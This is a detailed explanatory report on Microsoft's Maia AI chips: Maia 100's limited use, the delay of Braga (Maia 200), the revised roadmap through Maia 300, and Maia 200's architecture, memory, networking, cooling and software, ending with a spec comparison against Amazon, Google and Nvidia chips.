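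Six months later, at the developer conference *Microsoft Build 2024*, Nadella (2024) announced that the first Maia clusters were live and that Maia would "soon" serve some prompts from Copilot and Azure OpenAI users. Just before that, he had said that AMD's MI300X offered the best price for performance on GPT-4 inference, the kind of work Microsoft wanted Maia to do. In August, Xu and Ramakrishnan still described the chip as designed "to run production OpenAI models", which doesn't show whether it was running them yet. A slide by Russinovich from around this time marks the H100 and MI300X as available to customers and Maia 100 as "Internal", which could mean either that Maia was answering Copilot prompts or that it had never left testing.

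The June 2025 article in The Information, by Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu, described much less use than Microsoft had announced, though summaries of it differ in detail. The Decoder wrote that Maia 100 was still only in internal testing and did not run services such as ChatGPT or Copilot. DCD's *Microsoft delays production of Maia 100 AI chip to 2026* (2025) said that the chip powered none of Microsoft's AI services and that the company had used it only for training staff. TechSpot wrote more cautiously of "limited use beyond internal testing". All three summarize the same article, so they don't confirm each other. The article cited three unnamed people involved in the chip effort, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025). Microsoft declined to comment.

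In November 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and other analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote that Microsoft had neither made Maia 100 in high volume nor deployed it for production work. They gave no source, and they considered the limited rollout normal for a first generation. Microsoft's aims for that generation had included building up the software and getting liquid cooling to work, neither of which requires many users.

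However, Live Science's *Microsoft says its newest AI chip Maia 200 is 3 times more powerful* reported in 2026 that Maia chips had been running large workloads for Microsoft's own services, notably Copilot. The article was about Maia 200 and gave no figure for Maia 100's use. Maia 100 may have handled some Copilot prompts, as Nadella had promised, but too few for The Information's sources to count as production. The accounts of little use are more convincing because they fit the chip's weakness in decode and Microsoft has not countered them with a figure.

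Volume estimates also suggest a small program. Patel and Xie expected orders for Maia 100 to be quite low compared with Microsoft's orders from Nvidia and AMD, and put the largest single cluster at 2,048 chips, which would fill 64 racks. That is about 0.4% of the 485,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, that the research firm Omdia estimated Microsoft bought in 2024 alone, as DCD reported. The research group Epoch AI found no public evidence that Microsoft, Amazon or Meta had deployed its own chips on a large scale. By April 2026 it was counting Amazon's custom chips as well as Google's in its estimates of who owns the world's AI hardware, but its *Methodology* still described Microsoft as relying mainly on Nvidia.

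Even ten clusters of the largest size would have contained about 20,000 chips, less than half of the 42,000 Microsoft would have needed to break even in the most favorable case above. A chip also saves money only when it does work that a GPU would otherwise have done.

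## Why did the second chip arrive late?

Microsoft had hoped to put its second Maia chip into data centers in 2025, but on 27 June of that year The Information reported that mass production had slipped by at least six months, to 2026. The Information also predicted that the chip, code-named Braga, would fall well short of Blackwell, the GPU generation that Nvidia had released in late 2024, according to Deborah Sophia's summary for Reuters. A late chip would leave Microsoft buying even more from Nvidia, whose employees told The Information that Microsoft had been its largest customer in 2024.

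Before the delay, Microsoft planned to launch one inference chip a year: Braga in 2025, Braga-R in 2026 and Clea in 2027. It had also planned a separate training chip but dropped it in early 2024, according to The Decoder.

### Is Braga the same chip as Maia 200?

Braga is almost certainly the code name for Maia 200. Microsoft's launch announcement doesn't use the name, but The Next Platform's *Braga* page lists a January 2026 article that calls the new chip "Braga" Maia 200, and xpu.pub's *Microsoft Maia 200 Beats Blackwell’s Efficiency* (2026) also identifies Braga as Maia 200. The main dissenting account is GuruFocus' *Microsoft Recalibrates Its AI Chip Roadmap*, a July 2025 article on an investor site, which describes Braga as a follow-up to Maia 200.

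The dates also suggest that Braga and Maia 200 are the same chip. In June 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft had delayed Braga from 2025 to 2026. A few days later, *Microsoft adjusts AI chip roadmap, scales back designs through 2028* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the outlet's next article, gave the same delay for Maia 200. The Decoder's list of planned chips also has nothing between Maia 100 and Braga. GuruFocus probably treated one chip with two names as two chips.

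### From a design to a rack of chips

Engineers first describe a chip's circuits in a specialized programming language, then run test programs on a simulation of the chip and check the results. The simulation is far slower than a real chip, so thorough testing takes months. Testing also often requires more engineers than the design does.

At the design freeze, the team stops adding features and only corrects errors. Other engineers work out where each circuit goes on the die and how wires connect the circuits. Maia 200 has more than 140 billion transistors, and every signal has to reach its destination within the time the clock allows. Much of this layout work overlaps with the testing.

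The finished layout goes to TSMC, which makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip. For a 3-nanometer chip, a set costs tens of millions of dollars. Manufacturing the first wafers then takes three to four months, and mounting the dies beside their HBM and testing the packages takes a few more weeks. Engineers run real software on the first working samples, called first silicon, to look for faults that the simulator missed. A serious fault means new masks and another wait of several months. Volume production normally starts only when the samples pass, and those wafers also take three to four months to make.

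A change therefore takes more work and time the later it comes. Suppose a customer asks for a new number format. Early in the project, a few engineers can alter the tensor unit and write new tests for it. Near the freeze, other teams have already built on the old version and may have to change the compiler, many of the tests and the circuits that move data. If the tensor unit grows, the blocks around it also have to move. The chip repeats the same tile many times, so a small increase in the tile's size can disrupt the layout of the whole die. After first silicon, the same request requires a new set of masks and months of manufacturing.

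### The reported causes

OpenAI reportedly made such a request late in Braga's development, asking for new features that made the chip unstable in simulation, according to TechSpot. The Bridge Chronicle reported that design changes delayed the chip by several months, and attributed only some of those changes to OpenAI. These accounts don't name the features or explain what "unstable" meant. In a simulation, it could mean that the chip stopped responding or produced wrong results under some combinations of work.

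Microsoft had a good reason to agree. It was building the chip largely to run OpenAI's models, so a chip that lacked something they needed could have been of little use even if it arrived on time. Those models were changing quickly. In September 2024, late in Braga's planned design period, OpenAI released o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers and so spends much more time in decode. No report connects that release to Braga.

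Extra features need extra testing, but according to The Decoder, Microsoft's managers insisted on the original freeze date, and the pressure led to a wave of resignations. TechSpot reported that some teams lost up to 20% of their members.

Losing a fifth of a team can slow it by more than a fifth. If a team of 50 loses ten people and training their replacements occupies five of the remaining 40, the team has 35 people's worth of work left, or 30% less than before. The shortfall lasts until the newcomers know the design, which can take months on a chip this complicated. The people who left may also have been the only ones who understood why a particular circuit worked as it did.

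Reuters listed design changes, staffing constraints and turnover side by side as causes. In The Decoder's account, the late changes and the fixed deadline drove people away, and their departure delayed the chip further. The staff shortage may have been a separate problem that began earlier, but the summaries give no details of it.

In August 2026, The Information's *Microsoft's Homegrown AI Chip Effort Shows Signs of Life After Slow Start* reported that Microsoft delayed Maia 200 in 2025 after early tests "didn't meet internal goals". This could refer to the trouble in simulation or to tests on real chips.

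All these explanations come from one outlet's reporting, mostly from unnamed people. Employees who worked under that deadline might well blame the managers who set it. Microsoft gave a more flattering account of the same period in its launch announcement, saying that a detailed simulation of how language models compute and communicate guided Maia 200's design "from its earliest stages". The two accounts can both be true, since engineers would also use a good simulator to discover that a late feature had broken something.

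### Checking the delay against the calendar

Microsoft announced Maia 200 on 26 January 2026, 26 months after Maia 100. That date is consistent with the reported delay from 2025 to 2026, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft had planned a 2025 launch.

GuruFocus reported in July 2025 that the design had been finished the month before, six months late, which puts the original target at about December 2024. The chip itself was originally due in mid-2025, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence*. The plan therefore allowed about six months between the finished design and the chip's arrival, and the actual gap, from June 2025 to the launch, was about seven. If these dates are right, nearly all of the delay came before the design was finished. GuruFocus is a weak source, given its confusion over the names, but its date for the design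 is consistent with the other dates.

Microsoft's claim about speed covers only those later steps. It said AI models were running on Maia 200 within days of the first packaged chip's arrival, and that the time from first silicon to the first rack in a data center was less than half that of comparable programs. It didn't name the programs or give the number of months. With a design finished in June, the first packaged chips would have arrived around October or November, leaving roughly three months to get them into a rack. A comparable program would then have taken more than six months, which is plausible.

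So Microsoft could have been unusually fast after first silicon and still have delivered the chip late, because its preparations could not shorten the wait for a finished design. It had prepared the network and the liquid cooling in advance, and Dighe and Levin describe a simulator that let developers prototype models before they had the hardware.

The dates also help explain what the "early tests" in The Information's later account were. If the first chips had failed badly enough to need a complete new set of masks, the corrected chips would have come back in February 2026 at the earliest, after Maia 200 had reached Iowa. The tests were therefore more likely simulations, or trials of parts of the design on other hardware, before June 2025. A minor correction to the wiring would have taken less time, so the first chips could still have had a smaller fault.

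Maia 200 was only just arriving when Microsoft announced it. Microsoft's announcement describes the chip as "deployed" near Des Moines, but on the same day, Reuters' *Microsoft Maia 200 Joins Wave of Competition for Nvidia's AI Chips* (2026) reported that it was coming online that week, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) said it was still "making its way" to Iowa. TSMC must have started the wafers for these first chips by the autumn of 2025, but a first rack needs only a few dozen chips, so mass production could easily have begun in 2026, as The Information had reported. By August 2026, Microsoft had made tens of thousands of Maia 200 chips.

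The delay made Maia 200 less competitive because Nvidia's products kept improving. Had Maia 200 entered service in mid-2025, it would have arrived about half a year after Blackwell's release. By January 2026, Blackwell had been out for more than a year and Nvidia was preparing its successor, Rubin. TechSpot reported that Jensen Huang had questioned the point of building a custom chip no better than one a company could buy. But the prediction that Braga would fall well short of Blackwell may have been too pessimistic, since xpu.pub judged the two similar in raw performance.

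### The roadmap of July 2025

Microsoft's executives met the silicon team in late June 2025 and presented a new plan, according to Investing.com's summary of The Information's second article. The company would focus on less ambitious designs through 2028 and allow more time for some of the chips already in development.

The executives feared that Braga-R and Clea would also be late, and that Nvidia would be too far ahead by the time those chips arrived. Zafar reports in *Microsoft’s In-House AI Chip Delayed As Firm Worried About Losing To NVIDIA* that they therefore added an interim chip for 2027. Two of The Information's sources said it would probably be called Maia 280 and would link two Braga chips. Its performance would be between Braga's and Braga-R's. The name is one more sign that Braga was Maia 200.

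Linking two existing chips avoids much of the work that had delayed Braga. The team can reuse circuits it has already tested and laid out, and mainly needs to develop the connection, the package and the software that divides work between the two halves. But the linked pair uses about twice the silicon and twice the power of one Braga, so it produces roughly the same number of tokens per watt. It saves some energy because data travels a shorter distance between the halves.

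That makes it hard to believe the reported forecast by Microsoft's executives that the interim chip could be up to 30% better than Nvidia's 2027 products. Zafar's article says Microsoft wanted to compete on performance per watt, but in The Decoder's summary of the June article, Microsoft wasn't expected to rival Nvidia on that measure until Clea at the earliest. Putting two Bragas side by side would hardly change that. The 30% may have referred to another measure, such as cost. TrendForce's *Microsoft Reportedly Eyes 2027 Interim AI Chip Amid In-House Design Delays* (2025) repeats the figure without specifying the measure.

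GuruFocus reported that mass production of Braga-R was delayed until 2028, and Clea until some time after that. Shares in Marvell, which supplies components for Microsoft's chips, fell on the news.

| Chip | Original plan | Reported in June and July 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braga | 2025 | 2026 | Launched in January 2026 as Maia 200 |
| Maia 280, two linked Bragas | None | 2027 | No launch under this name |
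| Braga-R | 2026 | 2028 | No launch under this name |
| Clea | 2027 | After 2028 | Possibly Maia 300, due in 2027 |

### Maia 300 and the 2028 dates

In October 2026, Microsoft announced Maia 300 for 2027, which seems to contradict the revised roadmap. The Decoder wrote in June 2025 that Clea was "also known as Maia 300". If that is still true, Clea is back on its original schedule and is due at least a year earlier than GuruFocus reported.

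But Microsoft may have given the name Maia 300 to a different design. The Decoder's article came out just before news of the new roadmap, and Microsoft could easily have changed the names along with the plans. The interim chip was also due in 2027, so it is the other obvious candidate. However, Maia 300 can't simply be two linked Bragas, because its computing dies use TSMC's newer N2P process, while Braga uses a 3-nanometer one. Moving a design to a new process means redoing the layout and much of the testing.

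Maia 300 was probably under development in some form when the executives changed the plan. The picture accompanying Borkar and Dighe's article is labeled a prototype chip in its file name. If Microsoft had working samples by October 2026, it must have finished the layout by about that June, a year after the meeting. A new accelerator usually takes two years or more to design, so Maia 300 may well include work carried over from Braga-R or Clea.

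The 2028 dates could also prove nearly right. They referred to mass production, whereas Microsoft has promised that production deployments will begin in 2027. If the first racks arrive late that year and large volumes follow in 2028, the date reported for Braga-R will have been close. Microsoft was discussing 300,000 chips with TSMC for delivery in 2027, which would be too many for a small first batch, but the two companies were still negotiating in August 2026.

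Microsoft announced Maia 300 eight and a half months after Maia 200, compared with 26 months between Maia 100 and Maia 200. This doesn't necessarily mean Microsoft has become three times as fast, because it announced Maia 200 as the first chips were going into service and Maia 300 before production deployments had begun. Measured by first use in a data center, the gap between Maia 100 and Maia 200 was about 20 months. The gap between Maia 200 and Maia 300 will be between 12 and 23 months if Maia 300 enters service in 2027.

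## How does Maia 200 work?

Maia 200 is one large die with six stacks of HBM3E beside it in the package. The die measures about 820 square millimeters, according to ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Maia 100's die is the same size, but TSMC makes Maia 200 on a 3-nanometer process instead of a 5-nanometer one, so the new die has room for a third more transistors.

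| | Maia 100 | Maia 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 105 billion | over 140 billion |
| Main memory | 64 GB | 216 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 7 TB/s |
| SRAM | about 500 MB | 272 MB |
| Peak, BF16 | 0.8 petaFLOPS | 1.27 petaFLOPS |
| Peak, 8 or 9 bits | 1.5 petaFLOPS (9 bits) | 5.07 petaFLOPS (8 bits) |
| Peak, smallest format | 3 petaFLOPS (6 bits) | 10.1 petaFLOPS (4 bits) |
| Links to other chips, each way | 600 GB/s | 1,400 GB/s |
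| Maximum power | 700 W | 750 W |

Memory bandwidth, Maia 100's main weakness, has nearly quadrupled in Maia 200, while the SRAM has shrunk by almost half. Most big accelerators now spread their arithmetic over two or more dies. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) describes Maia 200 as the last one still using a single die. This keeps the package simple, but TSMC's machines can't print a much larger die, so Microsoft had to find the extra performance within the same area.

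Maia 200 gets most of its speed from small number formats. On an Nvidia H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the peak rate. On Maia 200 it quadruples the rate, and going to 4 bits doubles it again, so FP4 runs eight times as fast as BF16. According to Microsoft's August 2026 technical paper on the chip, the tensor unit reads 1,024 bytes of each input matrix per clock cycle in FP4 or FP8, but only 512 bytes in BF16. BF16 is therefore limited by the small number of 16-bit multipliers, which take up a lot of silicon, rather than by the supply of data. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. BF16 has eight significant binary digits and the more precise FP8 format has four, so one BF16 multiplier takes about as much space as four for FP8.

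Low-precision formats hurt training much more than inference. Training improves a model through many tiny corrections, which a coarse format rounds away. Near the value 1, neighboring numbers are 1/128 apart in BF16, 1/8 apart in the E4M3 version of FP8 and 1/2 apart in the usual FP4. A finished model tolerates coarse parameters well because it needs no more corrections. In BF16, Maia 200's peak throughput is only about 28% above that of the H100, a chip more than three years older. Saurabh Dighe, who leads system architecture for Microsoft's hardware, said in Semi Doped's *An Interview with Microsoft's Saurabh Dighe About Maia 200* (2026) that a chip for both training and inference would have looked very different and used more power.

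### From HBM to the arithmetic units

The die has four clusters, each with nine or ten tiles, whereas Maia 100 had 64 tiles in 16 clusters. The tenth tile is probably a spare. Dighe and Levin mention redundant tiles and SRAM, which let Microsoft use dies with small manufacturing defects. The advertised peak also fits nine working tiles per cluster, or 36 in total. Each tile's tensor unit can do 65,536 FP4 multiplications and as many additions per cycle, so 36 of them at 2.15 gigahertz give the 10,145 trillion operations per second on the specification sheet.

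Suppose the next multiplication needs a certain block of the model's parameters, which sits in HBM in FP4. The cluster's DMA engine, a circuit that copies data while the processors do other work, first fetches the block into the cluster's SRAM. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the cluster SRAM totals 192 megabytes, or 48 per cluster. Each tile has a DMA engine of its own, which copies a smaller piece into the tile's SRAM. The tiles have 80 megabytes between them, a little over 2 each. (The technical paper gives each tile 3 megabytes for the tensor unit's inputs alone, so it must count the memory differently.)

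The tensor unit multiplies this piece by the matching piece of the input and adds the products to a 32-by-32 block of running totals. It keeps the totals in 16 or 32 bits, because rounding them to 4 bits would make them too inaccurate. When the totals are complete, the vector processor applies the model's next function. The result can go straight into another multiplication in the same tile, or a DMA engine can send it to the cluster's SRAM, to HBM or to another chip.

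Each step up this hierarchy is faster but smaller. The SRAM can deliver a combined 80 terabytes per second, about eleven times as much as the HBM, according to *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (Shrout, 2026), a sponsored article that repeats Microsoft's specifications. The tile's input memory holds enough data to keep the tensor unit busy for more than 700 cycles, or about a third of a microsecond, which gives the DMA engines time to fetch the next piece.

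The chip uses semaphores to keep these steps in order, as Maia 100 did. Each command can wait for as many as two semaphores before it starts and set as many as two when it finishes, so one command triggers the next without help from a processor. Small control processors at the tile, cluster and chip levels queue the commands ahead of time.

That works as long as the program's steps are known in advance, which isn't always the case. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network, the router, chooses which groups of parameters will process each token. On Maia 200, the tensor unit computes the router's scores, the vector processor picks the groups, and the control processor in the same tile starts transfers the program has already prepared. Because the decision is made within the tile, it takes only a few cycles.

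### The on-chip network and number formats

An on-chip network connects the clusters, the HBM and the links to other chips. It has separate planes for data and control, so a semaphore signal of a few bytes doesn't have to queue behind a data transfer of several megabytes, which could leave a tile idle while it waits for the signal. Programs can also give urgent transfers priority within the data plane.

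The data plane can also broadcast. If all four clusters need the same block, the chip reads it from HBM once and sends it to all of them, which saves three reads of the slowest memory on the package. Tiles in the same cluster can read and write each other's SRAM directly.

The chip can store a number in one format and calculate with it in another. The tile's DMA engine includes a circuit, the reshaper, that converts between formats as fast as the data arrives. Parameters can therefore travel in 4 bits, which halves the traffic compared with FP8, and be converted to a wider format just before the calculation. Programs can also multiply FP4 parameters by FP8 intermediate results, which is useful because the intermediate results are harder to round.

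Maia 200 drops Maia 100's 9-bit format and supports the standard MX versions of FP4, FP6 and FP8, in which every group of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scale. FP6 runs no faster than FP8 but uses less energy. For models in which developers have set many parameters to zero, the chip can store only 4 or 8 of every 16 numbers and fill in the zeros when they arrive.

### Why software manages the SRAM

Like Maia 100, the chip uses its SRAM as scratchpads, which the program manages, rather than as a cache. A typical cache keeps the most recently used data, which works badly in decode because the chip reads tens of gigabytes of parameters for each token and doesn't reuse any of them until the next token. A cache would fill up with parameters the chip has just finished with and discard intermediate results it is about to use. With a scratchpad, the program overwrites the used parameters and keeps the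 intermediate results in place. Dighe and Levin give the example of attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, where the program can hold much of the working data in tile SRAM throughout.

Caches also need extra circuits to track what they hold. Studies cited in Microsoft's paper found that this overhead is 30–35% of area and energy, and that access takes 10–15% longer. On Maia 200, memory takes up less than a fifth of the die.

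However, the paper's references suggest that ordinary software gains only modestly from scratchpads. A classic proof shows that a simple cache with twice the capacity of a perfectly managed scratchpad needs at most about twice as many fetches from main memory. When researchers moved a set of scientific programs from caches to scratchpads by hand, the programs became 13% faster on average. Microsoft argues that inference suits scratchpads better than most work does because its data movements are predictable.

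### How fast can one chip decode?

None of this removes the need to read the parameters from HBM for every token. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token. In FP4 they occupy 50 gigabytes, so for a single conversation the memory sets a limit of

$$\frac{7{,}000\ \text{GB/s}}{50\ \text{GB}} = 140\ \text{tokens per second}$$

At two operations per parameter, each token takes 200 billion operations. If only the arithmetic mattered, the chip could produce

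$$\frac{10.1 \times 10^{15}}{2 \times 10^{11}} \approx 50{,}000\ \text{tokens per second}$$

A single conversation would fill only one of the tensor unit's 32 rows, which cuts this figure to about 1,600, still eleven times the memory limit. About 360 conversations have to share each read of the parameters before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

The earlier FP8 example also came to about 360. Going from FP8 to FP4 doubles the arithmetic rate and halves the data, so the chip produces twice as many tokens, but the balance between arithmetic and data movement stays the same. In BF16 the figure falls to about 180, because the arithmetic slows by a larger factor than the data grows.

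The calculation ignores the KV caches, which the chip also has to read for every token. The table below adds one gigabyte of cache per conversation, which is enough for about 6,000 tokens in 8-bit numbers, by Patel and Singh's figures for Llama 3 70B. The table still assumes full memory bandwidth and no network delays.

| Conversations | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip |
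|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 GB | 7.3 ms | 137 | 137 |
| 10 | 60 GB | 8.6 ms | 117 | 1,170 |
| 50 | 100 GB | 14.3 ms | 70 | 3,500 |
| 90 | 140 GB | 20 ms | 50 | 4,500 |
| 166 | 216 GB | 30.9 ms | 32 | 5,380 |

At 166 conversations, the memory is full, but the arithmetic units are running at only about 11% of their capacity. The first conversations added to the batch barely slow the others, while later ones add little output and slow everyone down. Response time also limits the batch size. Microsoft's paper gives 20 to 30 milliseconds per token as a typical target for a service, which in this example allows between 90 and 160 conversations.

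Mixture-of-experts models are less favorable still, because different conversations use different parameters and can't fully share each read from memory. With a large batch, the chip has to read nearly the whole model, not just the active part. The scales in the MX formats also add about 6% to the size of FP4 parameters. But newer models often have much smaller KV caches than Llama 3, which would allow more conversations.

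The chip can use its 10 petaFLOPS during prefill. A prompt of a few thousand tokens gives the tensor units thousands of rows to work on each time the chip reads the parameters, well above the 360 rows at which computing takes as long as reading the parameters from memory.

### What Microsoft measured

The most detailed measurements come from Microsoft itself. For the August paper, its engineers timed 6,143 matrix multiplications of sizes that occur in inference, with nine tiles per cluster running at 2 gigahertz. The best of the large multiplications reached 99.7% of the peak at that clock speed in BF16 and 96% in FP8, so the DMA engines evidently keep the tensor units supplied. These results are about 93% and 90% of the advertised peak, which assumes a slightly faster clock.

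The small multiplications, which are limited by memory, are closer to decode. The best results used only 51% of the peak memory bandwidth in BF16 and 56% in FP8. The paper attributes this to the small matrices, whose transfers end before the memory reaches full speed. Each test also loaded its inputs from HBM and wrote its result back there. A real program would probably do better, because it could fetch the next matrix while multiplying the current one. But if decode did get only half the peak bandwidth, a 30-millisecond step would have time for about 55 of the example's conversations instead of 160.

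Attention reached 1.65 petaFLOPS, according to ServeTheHome's report on Microsoft's talk at Hot Chips in August. That is only a third of the FP8 peak, but it exceeds the BF16 peak, so at least part of the calculation must have used a format smaller than BF16. Attention requires more work from the vector processors between multiplications, and their combined throughput is about 0.11 petaFLOPS in 16-bit formats.

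The paper has no measurements in FP4, the format behind the headline figure, and no power readings. Ahmad and colleagues call Microsoft's figures for arithmetic per watt and per square millimeter "dubious" but don't explain why. A sustained FP4 test with a power reading would largely settle whether those figures are accurate.

Microsoft also ran a complete model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and reported 2,434 tokens per second with 16,384 tokens of earlier text. The paper presents this as one conversation on one chip, which can't be right. The parameters in BF16 and the KV cache total 15 gigabytes, so memory bandwidth would limit that setup to about 460 tokens per second. Even with every number stored in 4 bits, the limit would be below 1,900. The paper puts the result at more than 70% of the estimated maximum, which implies a maximum somewhat under 3,500. About a dozen conversations decoded together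 on one chip would have roughly that limit, and one conversation spread over eight chips might too.

### Four chips in a tray

Microsoft designed Maia 200 mainly for models with around a trillion parameters. In FP4, such a model takes up 500 gigabytes, which is too much for one chip but fits in the 864 gigabytes of memory on a four-chip tray. Engineers split each matrix among the four chips, which then have to exchange partial results in every layer.

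Each chip has 28 Ethernet controllers on the die, each carrying 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. Together they provide the 1.4 terabytes per second in each direction. Twenty connect directly to the other three chips in the tray, and eight connect to switches. Ahmad and colleagues count 21 direct links and seven switched ones. The two accounts are nearly equivalent, because 20 links divide unevenly among three chips, as seven, seven and six, and Microsoft suggests using one switched link to make up the difference.

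A rack holds 48 chips in 12 trays and has four switches. Each chip has two links to each switch. A second layer of switches connects up to 128 racks, or 6,144 chips. Each rack switch has 96 ports for its chips but only 32 for the second layer, so when all the chips send data out of the rack at once, each gets a third of its switched bandwidth.

| Where the data is | Total memory there | Bandwidth per chip |
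|---|---|---|
| SRAM on the chip | 272 MB | 80 TB/s |
| HBM beside the chip | 216 GB | 7 TB/s |
| The other three chips in the tray | 648 GB | 1 TB/s |
| Other trays in the rack | 9.5 TB | 0.4 TB/s |
| Other racks | up to 1,300 TB | 0.13 TB/s when all chips send at once |

The heaviest traffic therefore has to stay in the tray. Dighe and Levin list partial results of split matrices and KV cache updates as traffic that stays among the four chips, while the switches carry lighter exchanges between trays. This suits inference better than training, where thousands of chips must regularly combine their corrections to the whole model.

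Delay matters as well as bandwidth. Microsoft estimates that a small message through the switches takes up to about 4 microseconds. A model with 80 layers that exchanges results twice per layer waits 160 times for each token, which at 4 microseconds each adds 0.64 milliseconds. This is small compared with the 7 milliseconds that one chip needs to read the 50 gigabytes in the decode example. But if eight chips share the reading, it takes only 0.9 milliseconds, and waiting for messages makes up about 40% of the total, so each added chip speeds up a reply by less than the one before.

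The communication library can exchange data in several ways. In a direct exchange, every chip sends its piece to all the others in one step. In a ring, each chip passes pieces to its neighbor, so eight chips need seven steps, but the links stay busy. Direct exchange is better for small messages and the ring for large ones. In tests with eight chips in two trays, Microsoft reached 78% of the theoretical limit for small messages and 94% for large ones.

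ServeTheHome reported a bandwidth of almost 1.3 terabytes per second when Maia 200 chips add up partial results, but at most 655 gigabytes per second when every chip sends different data to every other chip. Mixture-of-experts models use the second pattern to send each token to the right parameters, so they benefit less from the specified 1.4 terabytes per second.

### One Ethernet network and no network cards

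Maia 200 connects thousands of chips with a single network, while H100 systems usually have a second one for traffic between servers. The whole network uses Microsoft's own transport protocol, ATL, so a program addresses a chip in another rack the same way as one in the same tray.

ATL works with ordinary Ethernet switches and cables because the protocol runs in the controllers on the chips. It spreads each message's packets over many paths to avoid congestion and resends only the packets that go missing. It encrypts all traffic, as Maia 100's protocol did. Before a transfer begins, the receiving chip sends the address where the data should go. The sending chip then writes directly to that address in the receiving chip's SRAM or HBM, and neither controller needs a large buffer.

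Because the controllers are on the die, Microsoft doesn't have to buy, power or cool separate cards. The direct links save even more equipment, since they need no switch ports. By the paper's figures, a full cluster needs 512 switches in the racks and 128 in the second layer. If all 28 links of every chip went through switches in the same arrangement, the cluster would need 2,240, or 3.5 times as many. Microsoft says the network accounts for less than 20% of the system's cost.

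The savings come with some loss of flexibility. The fast links connect fixed groups of four chips, so a job that needs six or ten has to send part of its heavy traffic through the switches. A fixed group can also be harder to use fully when one of its chips fails. Microsoft could use the switched links to connect hundreds of thousands of chips, but has chosen a limit of 6,144 for inference.

### Power and cooling

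The 48 chips in a Maia 200 rack use up to 36 kilowatts, compared with 22 for the 32 chips in a Maia 100 rack, not counting other equipment. Microsoft stopped using the special wide rack it had built for Maia 100. Maia 200 fits the same rack and power design as the company's GPU servers, so one data center can hold both without special preparation.

Liquid carries heat away from the chips. In a data center with liquid cooling, the rack connects to the building's supply. Elsewhere, it uses a second-generation version of Maia 100's radiator-like sidekick, which Microsoft calls the Heat Exchanger Unit in its launch announcement.

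Operators can also set the clocks of the clusters, the on-chip network and the HBM separately. For prefill, they run both the arithmetic units and the memory fast. For decode, they keep the memory fast and slow down the arithmetic units, which are idle most of the time. In the fullest case in the decode table, the tensor units could in principle run at half speed without reducing output. Halving the clock also allows a lower voltage, so these units would use less than half the power.

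### Programming the chip

As on Maia 100, developers can run a PyTorch model with Microsoft's ready-made kernels or write new ones in Triton. Microsoft used ready-made kernels for the Qwen test and did not fuse any steps (combine them so that intermediate results stay in SRAM). Developers who want full control can use a low-level language based on C++, called NPL in the January announcements and NEPAL in the August paper.

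In NPL, the programmer makes the decisions that a cache would make automatically. Even a plain matrix multiplication needs at least two buffers in the tile's SRAM, so that the DMA engine can fill one while the tensor unit reads the other. The programmer has to fit both buffers and the results into a few megabytes. The program must also signal when a buffer is full and when it is free again. If the second signal is missing, the DMA engine may overwrite data that the tensor unit is still using, and the chip will produce a wrong answer without reporting an error. If two commands wait for each other, the program stops. If the buffers are too small, the program runs correctly but slowly.

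Besides the simulator, Microsoft supplies a cost calculator, which helps developers look for savings early on, and tools that measure how much accuracy a model loses in a smaller number format. In January 2026, it invited outside developers, startups and academics to apply for a preview of this software.

The burden matters more if many kernels need hand-tuning. ServeTheHome reports from the Hot Chips talk that kernels need tuning to the hardware for the best performance, and Microsoft's paper promises only "reasonable performance" from the compilers. But a few kernels account for most of a model's running time, as Shrout points out, so Microsoft's specialists can tune those by hand and leave the rest to the compiler. A new model with an unusual form of attention may still run slowly on Maia for weeks after Nvidia's larger community of programmers has tuned kernels for it.

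Language models can now do some of this work, but they are far better with Nvidia's tools than with anyone else's. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) notes that leading models write correct kernels for most simple tasks on Nvidia GPUs, but that their accuracy drops sharply on chips that rarely appear in their training data. Meta had the same problem with its own accelerator, according to *KernelEvolve* (2025), because public training data contains almost nothing about it. Its engineers had to add documentation on the chip to the material the model uses as it writes. NPL is new and Microsoft controls access to the tools, so models are unlikely to write it well either.

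The gap can close quickly once a model has the right documentation and a chip to test on. Chun's system of AI agents worked on an accelerator from the Korean company FuriosaAI, whose programming language is also new and has little documentation. The agents summarized the manual, measured the chip's behavior and tested one design after another. After 12 days, their three decode kernels ran about nine times as fast as the official versions, and each took at most 25% longer than the time needed just to move the parameters. Microsoft could give such a system much more detailed knowledge of its own chip and many more chips to test on.

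## How does Maia 200 compare with Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips?

When Microsoft launched Maia 200 in January 2026, it said the chip has "three times the FP4 performance of the third generation Amazon Trainium", higher FP8 performance than Google's seventh-generation TPU, and 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in Microsoft's own fleet. The comparisons with Amazon and Google concern peak arithmetic performance, so anyone can check them against published specifications, but the performance-per-dollar claim depends on costs and measurements that Microsoft does not disclose.

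The table below uses each maker's own figures. They come from Microsoft's August 2026 paper, AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and NVIDIA's description of Blackwell Ultra, the later version of its Blackwell GPU. TPU7x is Google's name for the chip most people call TPU v7.

| | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 | Blackwell (B200) | Blackwell Ultra (B300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
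| Peak, FP4 (petaFLOPS) | 10.1 | 2.5 | no figure | 10 | 15 |
| Peak, FP8 (petaFLOPS) | 5.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 144 GB | 192 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 750 W | no figure | no figure | 1,200 W | 1,400 W |

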